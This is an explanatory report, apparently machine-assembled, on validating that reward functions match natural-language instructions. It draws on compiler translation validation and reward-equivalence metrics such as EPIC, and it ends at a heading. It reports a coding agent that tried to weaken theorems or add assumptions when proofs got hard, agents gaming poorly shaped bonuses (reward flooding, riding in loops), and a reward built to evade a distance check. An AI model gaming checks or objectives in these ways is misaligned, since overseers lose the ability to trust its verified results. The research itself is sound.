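# Checking that a translated reward still means what the user asked for

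## From an instruction to a reward, and where the meaning can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to get the highest numerical score it can. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A *reward function* is the rule that produces this number. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy earns a higher expected total. Because training depends only on the score, an agent that learns well from a badly written reward function will become good at something the user didn't want.

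A reward function is one kind of *formal objective*, meaning anything a machine can use to score behaviour. Other kinds include a logical formula that a course of action either satisfies or breaks, and a set of tests that a program has to pass. People usually start with an *instruction*, a request in ordinary language, which a *translator* (an engineer, a program or a language model) turns into a formal objective. The objective is *faithful* if it means the same thing as the instruction. Checking this is awkward because it requires comparing mathematics with a sentence.

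### A robot, a parcel and a wet floor

Suppose a user tells a delivery robot, "Take the parcel to the desk and don't go over the wet floor." The translator writes a reward function in which the robot gains 10 points for delivering the parcel, loses 1 point for every step, and loses *w* points for crossing the wet patch. The translator still has to pick a value for *w*.

Two routes lead to the desk. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses the wet patch, so it earns 10 − 4 − *w*, or 6 − *w*. The dry route takes 8 steps and earns 10 − 8 = 2. The robot can also refuse the job by staying where it is, which earns 0. On some days boxes block the dry route, so the robot has to either cross the wet patch or refuse.

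| Penalty *w* | Short route earns | Dry route earns | Refusing earns | Best choice, dry route open | Best choice, dry route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | cross | cross |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | take the dry route | cross |
| 7 | −1 | 2 | 0 | take the dry route | refuse |

At *w* = 2 an optimal robot always crosses the wet floor, so the translator has clearly made a mistake. At 5 it crosses only when boxes block the dry route. At 7 it never crosses, so when the dry route is blocked it refuses to deliver the parcel. The behaviour changes at *w* = 4, where the two routes tie, and at *w* = 6, where crossing and refusing tie. Every value between 4 and 6 therefore leads to the same choices as 5, and every value above 6 to the same choices as 7.

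Both of the higher penalties fit the instruction. "Don't go over the wet floor" can mean "avoid it if you can", which matches 5, or "never", which matches 7. Each of these is a *reading*, a precise meaning that the instruction can reasonably have. The robot behaves the same way under both penalties when the dry route is open, but the blocked route is a *distinguishing case*, a situation in which they give different results.

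The number 7 also doesn't mean "never" by itself. Suppose the translator raised the reward for delivery from 10 to 20 and changed nothing else. Crossing at *w* = 7 would then earn 20 − 4 − 7 = 9, and the robot would drive through the puddle whenever boxes blocked the other way. The penalty's effect depends on the other terms, so a reviewer who inspects only the penalty can wrongly approve it.

### Reward code, formulas and tests

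Language models now write all three kinds of objective. For rewards, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a plain-language description of a small grid world, such as one where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model returned a Python function, as models do in the earlier systems Eureka and Text2Reward. At every step of training, the function receives what the agent observed and did, along with facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying, and returns a reward. Before training, the researchers ran each function on dummy inputs and sent it back to the model if it crashed. This check catches broken code, but the parcel robot's function would pass it at any value of *w*.

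Translation into logical formulas often goes by the name *autoformalization*. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, surveyed 81 papers on turning ordinary language into formal languages for reasoning. Many of the target languages serve mathematics or planning, but a good number of the papers translate into temporal logics, which describe how things unfold over time. The best-known of these, linear temporal logic (LTL), has an operator G for "always" and an operator F for "eventually". Under the reading "never", the parcel instruction becomes

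G ¬wet ∧ F desk

or, in words, "at no time on the wet patch, and at some time at the desk". When boxes block the dry route, no course of action satisfies this formula. Crossing breaks the first half and refusing breaks the second. The reward function with *w* = 7 settles the matter in favour of refusing, while the formula leaves it open, so two translators who agree on the reading can still write objectives that differ on a blocked day. The reading "avoid it if you can" needs an extra symbol for whether the dry route is open: (open → G ¬wet) ∧ F desk.

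Tests are easier for the translator to write. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, puts them at the light end of a range of specifications that language models can draft. The heavier kinds include contracts, which are conditions that a program checks as it runs, and logical specifications, which a prover checks for every possible input. Such drafts can be useful. Lahiri reports that model-written conditions on a function's output caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of bugs from large Java projects. A test for the robot might be "with the dry route open, it reaches the desk without touching the wet patch". The penalty of 2 fails this test, and 5 and 7 both pass. To separate 5 from 7, somebody would have to decide what the user meant for the case where the dry route is blocked, and then write a test for it.

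### Three steps from the wish to the behaviour

Three steps separate what a user wants from what a robot does. The user puts the wish into words, a system translates the words into a formal objective, and the robot learns a behaviour from that objective. This report is about the second step, but the other two still matter because failures in them can look exactly like a bad translation.

According to a summary in Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind researchers drew a related distinction between an ideal specification (the "wishes"), a design specification (the "blueprint") and a revealed specification (the "behaviour"). Their scheme does not treat the user's words separately. Adding them is worthwhile because the step from words to objective is the only one of the three where a checker can compare two written texts.

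The meaning can first change between the user's wish and the words, because users who want different things may say the same sentence. One user knows that the robot's motor is not waterproof, and means "never". Another would rather not have wheel marks in the corridor, and means "if you can help it". Lahiri gives an example from programming, a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of each number, while another expects [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number gone. A human developer would draw on knowledge of the business, or ask, whereas a language model, in Lahiri's account, falls back on statistical patterns in its training data.

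A translator can also make mistakes when the instruction is unambiguous. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had the model Qwen3.6-Flash write a logical formula for a short, exact task, which was to find the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, and return −1 if there is no such position. Only 5 of 30 attempts were correct. The most common formula, which appeared 8 times, accepted the right answer but also accepted −1 for every list. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is 1 (counting positions from 0), but a faulty program that returned −1 would also have passed. A vote among the 30 attempts would have chosen this formula.

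Let ⟦η⟧ be the set of behaviours the user intends by the instruction η, and ⟦ψ⟧ the set the formula ψ admits. Dai and colleagues call the formula *sound* if ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧, so that everything it admits is intended, and *complete* if ⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧, so that it admits everything intended. A correct translation is both, and the popular formula was complete but unsound. (Lahiri uses the two words the other way round, calling a specification sound if it rejects no valid program and complete if it rejects the invalid ones.) A reward function ranks behaviours rather than admitting or rejecting them, so the definitions do not apply to it directly. One way to apply them is to treat the behaviours an optimal policy chooses as the admitted set. The penalty of 2 is then unsound on either reading, because it leads the robot across the wet floor even though the dry route is open.

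For ambiguous text, Dai and colleagues take ⟦η⟧ to be the reading the user has in mind. By that standard, only one of the penalties 5 and 7 can be correct for a given user, although both fit what the user said. The translator is therefore responsible for details the user left out. That is reasonable for the user with the delicate motor, but a checker who has only the sentence cannot fully apply the standard, because the sentence rules out 2 but does not determine whether 5 or 7 is correct.

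Finally, training can fail even when the objective is correct. In one of the grid worlds that Wang and colleagues used, the built-in reward is given only when the agent has found the key, opened the door and reached the goal, which is exactly the task. Agents trained on this reward alone succeeded 2.3% of the time, because an agent that explores at random hardly ever completes the whole sequence. Bonuses for intermediate steps can help, and the language model had to write these. But the bonuses introduced faults in the step from words to objective. The two common ones were "reward flooding", in which bonuses accumulate without the agent finishing the task, and misunderstandings of what the inputs to the reward function meant.

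An observer who sees only a failing agent cannot tell which step caused the failure. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the steps by comparing two sources of variation. In the same key-and-door world, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between reward functions that the model wrote from one description, against 0.3 points between training runs on one function. The translation mattered far more than the training there, though the estimate is rough. The reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance, with an interval from 66% to 100%. In simulated robot-control tasks, the larger estimates were for training and unexplained variation. The researchers could make this comparison because each grid world has a built-in test of success. The owner of the parcel robot has no such test, and would need a formal objective already known to be right to build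 one.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* establishes whether a product meets its specification, and *validation* establishes whether the specification was the right one. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm with phrasing these in 1984 as the questions "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" NASA's engineering handbook makes the same distinction. Verification tests are based on the approved list of requirements, while validation tests are based on the description of how people will use the system. Engineers run validation tests on an end product in realistic or simulated conditions. That may be late for a reward function, because a robot could soak its motor before anyone notices that the penalty is wrong.

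In the parcel example, the formal objective is the specification. Verification means checking, against the arithmetic in the table, whether a robot trained with *w* = 7 stays off the wet patch. The table can't be used for validation, which means checking whether *w* should have been 7.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote *In reply to comments* (1989) to answer critics of a proposal to teach beginners to derive programs from formal specifications. He separated the "correctness problem", how to design an engine that meets the specification, from the "pleasantness problem", whether such an engine is the one we would like to have. He wanted the specification to act as a "logical firewall" between them, because correctness calls for "symbol manipulation" and pleasantness for "psychology and experimentation". *Trust by design* (2026), a case study in system modelling, instead treats modelling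 as an activity that should pass seamlessly between informal and formal statements. On either view, a translator turns an informal text into a formal one, so symbol manipulation alone cannot settle whether the two agree.

Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In software testing, an oracle is a source that supplies the right answer. Dai and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their definitions, since ⟦η⟧ is known only to the user. But people can still misjudge a specification when they read it. Lahiri describes one, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays, and it forbade repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automated check showed that an empty list would always satisfy it, because it did not require the result to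 include the common elements. The check used sample inputs with their correct outputs, and tested whether the specification would reject altered outputs. Somebody had already recorded part of the intent in those samples, so the check could compare the specification with them without direct access to anyone's intentions.

Mensfelt and colleagues build this gap into their definition of autoformalization. They separate a *semantic equivalence criterion*, which defines when the informal and formal expressions mean the same thing, from a *validation criterion*, which is a computable approximation to it. For the parcel robot, a validation criterion might be that no optimal policy crosses the wet patch while the dry route is open. A computer can check this from the reward function and a map, and the check would reject the penalty of 2. It would accept both 5 and 7, although only 7 keeps the robot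 off the wet patch when boxes block the corridor, which matters to a user whose motor is not waterproof.

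## How compiler translation validation works

A compiler translates programmers' code into code a processor can run. Like the parcel robot's translator, it can produce output that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. Checking a compiler's translation is easier, though, because the original and the translation are both in programming languages, and compiler writers have been doing it for decades.

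*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking each run of a compiler instead of proving once that the compiler translates every program correctly. Proving a whole compiler correct takes a great deal of work, and even a minor revision of the compiler means redoing the proof. In translation validation, the compiler turns a source program S into a target program T, and a second program, the *validator*, accepts T only if it can show that T preserves the meaning of S. The validator's proof covers only that pair of programs and doesn't depend on how the compiler produced T. This approach is attractive for rewards too, because nobody can prove that a language model will translate every instruction correctly, but a single reward function may be short enough to check.

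In this design, an analyser looks for a proof that T implements S. If it finds one, it passes the proof to a checker so simple that a person could almost verify the checker by reading it. Otherwise it returns a *counterexample*, a scenario in which T behaves differently from S.

### One small optimisation, step by step

Suppose a program runs a loop *n* times. On each pass it sets a variable *k* to 5 and adds *k* to a total *s*. The compiler saves work by setting *k* once, before the loop starts.

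| Point | Source S | Target T |
|---|---|---|
| Start | s := 0; i := 0 | s := 0; i := 0; k := 5 |
| Top of loop | while i < n | while i < n |
| Loop body | k := 5; s := s + k; i := i + 1 | s := s + k; i := i + 1 |
| End | print s | print s |

The validator first matches points in the two programs. Here it pairs the tops of the loops and the two print statements. The programs may do different things between matched points.

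Next it relates the variables. Writing T's variables with a prime, the relation at the top of the loop is

s = s′, i = i′ and k′ = 5.

The source's own *k* is missing because S has not yet set it when it first reaches the loop.

The validator then has to prove that the relation holds when both programs first reach the top of the loop, and that every pass preserves it. At first, both totals and both counters are 0, and k′ is 5. If the relation holds and i < n, both programs run the loop body. S adds 5 to its total, T adds k′, which is also 5, and both counters go up by one. Nothing changes k′, so the relation holds again at the top. When the counters reach n, both programs leave the loop and print the same total. This proves that the outputs match for every value of n, including values that nobody has tested.

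Now suppose the source changes *k* halfway through each pass, so that the loop body is k := 5; s := s + k; k := 7; s := s + k; i := i + 1. If the compiler still moves the first assignment out of the loop, k′ is 5 when the loop starts but 7 after one pass, and the proof fails. The validator can return n = 2 as a counterexample, since S prints 24 and T prints 26. With n = 1 both print 12, so a test with a single pass would miss the error.

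Pnueli and colleagues use a function *f* that maps each state of T to a state of S. If *x* is a starting state of T, then *f*(*x*) must be a starting state of S. If T can go from *x* to *x′* in one step, then S must be able to go from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*x′*). S may stay in the same state while T executes intermediate instructions.

Pnueli and colleagues tried this on a program in SIGNAL, a language for systems that respond to streams of inputs. The program reads a number, counts down from it to 1, then reads another. The compiled version runs several instructions for each number, and its variables match those of the SIGNAL program at only one place in its loop. They could automate the search for *f* because this compiler always produced a loop of the same shape. They saw no chance of an algorithm that would work for any pair of programs. They also remarked that if there were no place at which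 to compare two programs, it would be unclear in what sense one implemented the other.

### Verified validators and compilers that supply proofs

A validator is itself a program and can contain mistakes. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, writes ≈ for the relation "preserves the meaning of", which in practice often runs one way and lets the target do less than the source allows. A validator is *verified* if somebody has proved that, for all S and T,

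Validate(S, T) = true ⟹ S ≈ T.

An unverified compiler combined with a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. If the validator rejects the output, the system reports an error. When both programs are in the same language, as in the loop example, the system can also fall back on the unoptimised version.

No program can decide S ≈ T for every possible pair, so a validator has to reject any translation it cannot prove correct, including some that are correct. A validator that rejected everything would still meet the definition, so tests are needed to measure how often a validator accepts correct translations.

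The compiler can help the validator by passing on hints about which variables correspond. In *credible compilation*, the compiler supplies a full proof of S ≈ T, so the validator only has to check the proof. In *proof-carrying code*, the compiler instead supplies a proof that T has some stated property, such as never accessing memory it shouldn't, and the proof need not mention S.

A translator of the parcel instruction could supply a proof of the second kind, such as a proof that an optimal robot stays off the wet floor when the dry route is open. This is true for penalties of both 5 and 7, so the proof would not help to choose between them.

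### Alive2 and the seL4 kernel

LLVM is a compiler framework for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. It turns a program into an intermediate language, then improves it in many small passes. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that compares a function before and after a pass. The tool turns the comparison into a logical formula and gives it to an automatic solver called Z3, which looks for an input on which the new version behaves incorrectly.

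Alive2 replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body to keep the formula manageable. The error in the optimisation above appears only on the second pass, so Alive2 would miss it with a single copy. Lopes and colleagues advise at least two copies for ordinary optimisations, and as many as 64 for some that restructure loops.

The team ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite, in which about 36,000 functions test these passes. It flagged 121 violations, of which 15 came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. They reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication. The suite's built-in tests, which look for an expected piece of text in the output, seldom failed on the same functions.

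Alive2 also misses some bugs. It caught 29 of 36 known bugs that Lopes and colleagues picked at random. Five of the misses came from a simplification in how it models memory, one from an infinite loop, and one from a loop that needs about 65,000 iterations to finish. On whole programs, Alive2 leaves most compiler changes undecided. For the database SQLite, the compiler changed about 12,200 functions in the passes under test. Alive2 proved 2,314 of these changes correct and found 38 violations. It ran out of time or memory on 2,202, and another 7,543 used features it didn't support.

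Lopes and colleagues wanted no false alarms. When Alive2 encounters an instruction it does not model, it treats the result as unknown, and if an apparent bug depends on that unknown, it lists the unsupported feature instead of reporting a bug. *Alive2 Part 2*, a blog post about the project, describes a script that skips unsupported passes to avoid wasting people's time. This is sensible for finding bugs, but the lack of a bug report from Alive2 is much weaker evidence that a translation is correct than acceptance by one of Leroy's validators. Designers of a reward checker would also have to choose between avoiding false alarms and rejecting whatever the checker can't prove. An engineer drafting a reward may want few false alarms, while an owner about to run the robot near water needs the stricter checker.

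*Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (Wang and Xie, 2024) tried language models on the cases that Alive2 could not decide. The best model judged up to 88% correctly on a balanced test set of 80 changes. Another program then searched for inputs that would confirm some of the errors the model predicted, but nothing checked its predictions that a change was correct.

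Researchers have also carried the method all the way to machine code for a smaller and more important program, the seL4 operating system kernel. Its C source code already had a formal proof of correctness, but a compiler bug could still have introduced errors into the kernel that people ran. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) extended the proof from 9,500 lines of C to the binary. It covered every function in the earlier proof, but not the assembly routines or the memory accesses that control hardware. The validation handled the output of unmodified gcc 4.5.1 at optimisation level 1, and most of the kernel at level 2. This required formal models of both C and the ARM processor.

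### Compilers and proofs written by language models

Finding the relation and the proof used to require either a compiler that changed code in predictable ways or a patient expert. In 2026 language models began to do much of this work. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) concerns programs that a language model has translated from C into Rust. The model may restructure the code in any way, so a validator cannot rely on loops having a fixed shape. Instead, AI agents write a proof for each translation. Nobody has to trust the agents, because a *proof assistant*, a program that checks formal proofs, rejects any faulty proof. Across translations of 519 C programs, validation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average.

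Agents can also prove that a program matches a more readable description of its behaviour. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) did this for 35 smart contracts, which are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control money. Proofs for the nine contracts they measured in detail took between 6 and 35 hours each. They point out that a mistake in the description can make the proof fail but cannot let it prove something false about the program. For most contracts, however, a script drafts the description from the contract's own source code, and an agent then corrects it against the compiled program. If the programmer had misunderstood what the owner wanted, the description would probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof would still succeed.

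*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a whole compiler in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. The agent also wrote the definition of the source language, the model of the processor and the proofs. Most of Axon's optimisations have no correctness proofs of their own, so they supply a certificate on each run, and a verified checker discards the optimisation if the certificate fails. An early version of one optimisation made the mistake in the loop example, assuming that a variable set to a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout. The checker rejected the optimisation on a loop that used several constants but allowed it on loops where the assumption held.

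In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), Rinard had a coding agent build three optimisations, each once with certificates and once with a full proof. The optimisation that removes unreachable code took the agent 18 minutes to build with certificates and almost six hours with a full proof. Across all three, full proof took roughly ten times as much effort as certificates, or about four times as much when Rinard included the work of improving the shared checker.

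Two difficulties with Axon matter for rewards. When a proof became hard, the agent sometimes tried to weaken the theorem or add assumptions to it. A proof assistant will accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem, so somebody still has to read what the theorem states. The compiler also stored values in a part of the processor that macOS reserves. An ordinary test run caught this error, but a correctness proof could easily have missed it because Rinard's model described the hardware and left out the operating system.

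### What the method needs

All of these systems depend on a *semantics* for each language, a definition of what any text in that language means, and somebody has to write one if it is missing. In *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers*, Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues (2024) studied a problem close to the reward problem, because the text they translated included a specification. Their source language, Viper, combines a program with a statement of what it should do, and an existing tool translates both into a simpler language called Boogie. For each run of the tool, they generated a proof that if the Boogie version is correct, the Viper version is too. They succeeded for every program in their evaluation, but first had to write a formal semantics for a core part of Viper because they knew of none.

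LLVM shows the problems a vague semantics can cause. Its English reference document didn't specify how the "select" instruction, which picks one of two values, should treat certain undefined values. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible meanings and found that different parts of the compiler relied on different ones, which led to wrong code in real use. A solver could expose the conflict but couldn't decide which meaning was right, so the developers had to agree on one and then repair both the document and the compiler.

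The method also needs a stated relation between source and target that specifies what must match and what may differ. In the loop example, the printed total must match, but the value of *k* may differ. The Ethereum proofs leave out the fees that a contract's users pay, so they give no assurance about them. For the parcel robot, someone would have to decide whether the relation covers only the route or also the time taken.

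Finally, the checker has to be more trustworthy than the translator. Axon's certificate checker has about 1,000 lines, not much less than the 1,350 lines of the optimisations it checks, so its trustworthiness comes from a further 4,500 lines of proof rather than from its size. Alive2 relies on Z3, and Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3 that could make it return wrong answers. Even Axon depends partly on human judgement, because Rinard scanned but did not rigorously audit the about 200 lines that define the source language and the 500 that model the processor.

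### Running both sides and comparing

Kirsch (2026), in *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, arranges these parts in a *commuting square*. One side of the square runs the source program directly. The other side translates it, runs the translation and carries the result back into the terms of the source. The square commutes if both give the same result on a declared list of observable facts:

run(S) = back(run(T)).

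A check of this kind covers only one program with one set of inputs, unlike the proof about the loop. But it is easy to automate, and when it fails, it shows where. In an example from Kirsch, a two-instruction RISC-V program jumped past its own end. When the program was run directly, the processor halted at the next step because there was no instruction there. In the translation, a logical model of the processor, the machine kept running. The check reported the exact step where the two disagreed and the field that differed, "halted", which led to a fix.

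Kirsch's main example starts with a question about a C program. An ordinary compiler turns the program into RISC-V code, and further translators convert that code into a form a solver can handle. Every step from the RISC-V code onwards has a square, but the step from C doesn't, because the system has no interpreter for C and no way to carry RISC-V results back into C. Kirsch fixes the compiler's version and settings so that the same input always gives the same output, but the compiler can still make the same mistake every time. A comparison with an independent C verifier on a collection of programs adds some evidence.

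Where a square exists, it depends on the interpreters being correct. Kirsch assumes they are and tests that assumption against independently produced tools. Kirsch also states that language models wrote all of the code and most of the paper's text, and that no human reviewed either for semantic correctness. A reader can rerun the measurements with a script, and a proof assistant checks the central theorems. Without human review, it is harder to establish whether the definitions describe the real languages correctly.

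### The same square for an instruction

The parcel robot can fill most of the places in this scheme.

| What the check needs | For a compiler | For the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| A source | the program S | "Take the parcel to the desk and don't go over the wet floor" |
| A translation | the program T | a reward function with penalty *w* |
| A way to run the translation | a processor or interpreter | calculate the best route on a given map |
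| A way to carry the result back | match the variables | describe the route: crossed, went round or refused |
| Facts to compare | printed values | delivery, and contact with the wet patch |
| A way to run the source | an interpreter for the source language | nothing |

On a map where boxes block the dry route, the best route under a penalty of 5 crosses the wet patch. A computer can work this out and describe it in plain words. The comparison also needs a way to compute the behaviour that the user's sentence requires on the same map, but nothing executes an English sentence in this way. A person or a language model could read the sentence and predict what the robot should do, but the prediction would depend on how they interpreted "don't".

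The translator can get a working square by writing a formula first. A computer can evaluate the earlier formula for "never", G ¬wet ∧ F desk, on any route. When the dry route is open, the formula is true for that route but false for the wet route, which a penalty of 2 favours. The check therefore fails and returns the open corridor as a counterexample. This check compares the reward with the formula, but the step from the sentence to the formula still has no square, like the step from C in Kirsch's system.

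## When two reward functions ask for the same thing

A validator checks whether a particular relation holds between the original and its translation. In the compiler example, both programs only had to print the same total. Requiring two reward functions to give the same number at every step would be too strict. If the translator doubled every number in the parcel robot's reward, so that delivery earned 20 and the penalties were 2 for each step and 2*w* for the puddle, every route's total would double and the robot would choose the same route as before. This change is called *positive scaling*, and it is harmless only when it applies to every number in the function. In the earlier example, doubling only the delivery reward sent a robot with *w* = 7 through the puddle.

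Researchers usually call two reward functions equivalent if the same policies are optimal under both. This relation is symmetric, unlike the one-way relation that many compiler validators use.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Engineers often add bonuses for progress, like those in the key-and-door world, to help an agent learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the optimal policies unchanged. The designer chooses a *potential*, a function Φ that gives a number to every state the agent can be in. Each step from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra

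γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The parcel example uses γ = 1, so the only penalty for delay is the one point lost per step.

Over a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the potential is zero wherever the task can end, every path from the same start gains the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of those paths does not change.

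Suppose the robot's floor is divided into squares. The desk is four squares straight ahead, past the wet patch, and the dry route goes two squares up, four along and two down. Let the potential be minus the distance to the desk, so that a step nearer gains 1 and a step further away loses 1. The short route gains 4. The dry route takes two steps away from the desk and six towards it, so it also gains 4. A robot that refuses stays at a potential of −4 until the task ends, when the potential becomes 0, so it gains 4 too.

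A careless translator might instead give 3 points for every step closer to the desk and deduct nothing for moving away. The table shows the totals for *w* = 5.

| Behaviour | Original reward | With the potential | With 3 points per step nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Dry route | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Refuse | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Walk back and forth for 100 steps, then stop | −100 | −96 | 50 |

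Under the careless bonus, the robot loses 1 for a step away and earns 3 − 1 = 2 for a step back, so each pair of steps earns it 1. However long it has been pacing, it earns more by taking another pair of steps than by delivering now, so without a time limit it never delivers the parcel. In an early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received bonuses for progress towards a goal and similarly learned to ride in a loop. Ng and colleagues traced several known faults of this kind to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

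Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, require terminal states to have a potential of zero when tasks are finite. This condition is easy to overlook. Suppose *w* = 7, boxes block the dry route, and the translator does not reset the potential for a robot that refuses. Crossing now earns −1 + 4 = 3 and refusing still earns 0, so the robot drives through the puddle because of a bonus that was only meant to speed up training.

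Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other added term can change the optimal policy in some environment, so without further knowledge of the environment, scaling and potentials are the only safe changes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, combine the two into one definition. Reward functions R_A and R_B are equivalent if there is a positive number λ and a potential Φ such that, for every step,

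R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where *a* is the action taken. On a small map a computer can test this directly, since it is a set of linear equations with one unknown for λ and one for the potential of each square.

Checking that two rewards are equivalent doesn't show whether training will succeed, because an agent can learn much better from one than from the other. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of a potential depends on the agent's initial estimates of its actions' value and on the rewards it already receives. They improve learning by adding a constant to the potential, which doesn't change the preferences the reward encodes.

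### The same behaviour on one map or on all of them

When the dry route is open, a robot with *w* = 5 and a robot with *w* = 7 both take it, but their rewards are still different under the definition. With γ = 1, a potential adds nothing to a trip that ends where it began. Stepping onto a dry square and back gives a total reward of −2 for both robots, so λ would have to be 1. Stepping onto the wet square and back gives −7 with *w* = 5 and −9 with *w* = 7, and no potential can remove that difference.

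The two penalties already produce different rankings on the open map. The dry route comes first under both, but crossing ranks above refusing with *w* = 5 and below it with *w* = 7. Comparing optimal policies cannot detect this difference until boxes rule out the dry route, whereas comparing the full rankings detects it without any boxes.

Even reward functions that lead to the same choices on two maps can lead to different choices on a third. On the open and blocked maps, the robot makes the same choices with a penalty of 20 as with a penalty of 7. But suppose the desk is only two steps away, through the wet patch, and there is no other route. With the smaller penalty, crossing earns 10 − 2 − 7 = 1, so the robot crosses, while with a penalty of 20 it refuses. A penalty of 7 seemed to rule out crossing in the original corridor, but it doesn't in this smaller office.

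Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards on a three-by-three grid, Path and Cliff, that have the same optimal policy if every move goes where the agent intends. If the floor of the same grid is slippery, the best policy under Cliff takes a row with lower reward to avoid the risk of falling, and the best policy under Path does not. A translator who tests only on a floor that isn't slippery would have no reason to prefer either reward.

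### EPIC: a distance between rewards

Two independently written rewards will seldom be exactly equivalent, so it is useful to know how far apart they are. Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which a computer can calculate without training an agent. Its first step removes the effect of any potential by putting each reward into a *canonical form*:

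C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and a randomly drawn action A. Adding a potential Φ to R changes the first term by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The average of γR(s′, A, S′) then contains −γΦ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′), and the average of −R(s, A, S′) contains +Φ(s), which cancels the −Φ(s). The last term removes the remaining constants, so rewards that differ only by a potential have the same canonical form.

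The second step draws a sample of steps from a chosen *coverage distribution* and calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores positive scaling. The EPIC distance is the *Pearson distance*

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. For Path and Cliff it is 0.27.

The calculation is easy in the parcel robot example. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* that when a reward depends only on the state the agent enters, its canonical form is just the reward minus its average. If the floor has 20 squares, one of them the desk and another wet, and the sample enters each square equally often, the distances are as follows.

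| Penalties compared | EPIC distance | Choices on the open and blocked maps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 0.13 | differ when the dry route is open |
| 5 and 7 | 0.07 | differ when it is blocked |
| 7 and 20 | 0.23 | the same on both |

The pair that agrees on both maps has the largest EPIC distance. This is correct, because EPIC covers every possible map, including the small office where 7 and 20 disagree. So a validator can't accept a translation just because the distance is below a threshold. A limit of 0.1 would accept 5 as a translation of 7 and reject 20.

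What the distance does provide is a bound on *regret*. If the owner wants R_A and the robot optimises R_B, the regret is the reward the owner loses, measured by R_A. Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the owner's reward. K measures how thinly the coverage distribution samples the steps that optimal agents take. For every such step, K times its probability in the sample must be at least its probability under the optimal policies. The bound guarantees that regret vanishes as D goes to zero, in any environment that meets this condition. As a number it is often useless. With 20 squares, five actions and a sample spread evenly over all combinations, K can be as large as 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000. If γ is 0.95, the factor in front of the owner's reward and the distance is then 640,000.

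The choice of coverage distribution can also hide a fault. If the sample never enters the wet square, all penalties produce the same rewards on it, and the distance between any two of them is 0. If an optimal robot would cross the square, K does not exist and the bound doesn't apply, but you can't tell this from the distance. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to test this. In a maze, it matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 when the sample came from random movement and 0.00005 when it came from an expert, because neither went near the spot often enough. When the sample mixed the two, the distance was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 by the true reward, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward itself.

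### What DARD and STARC change

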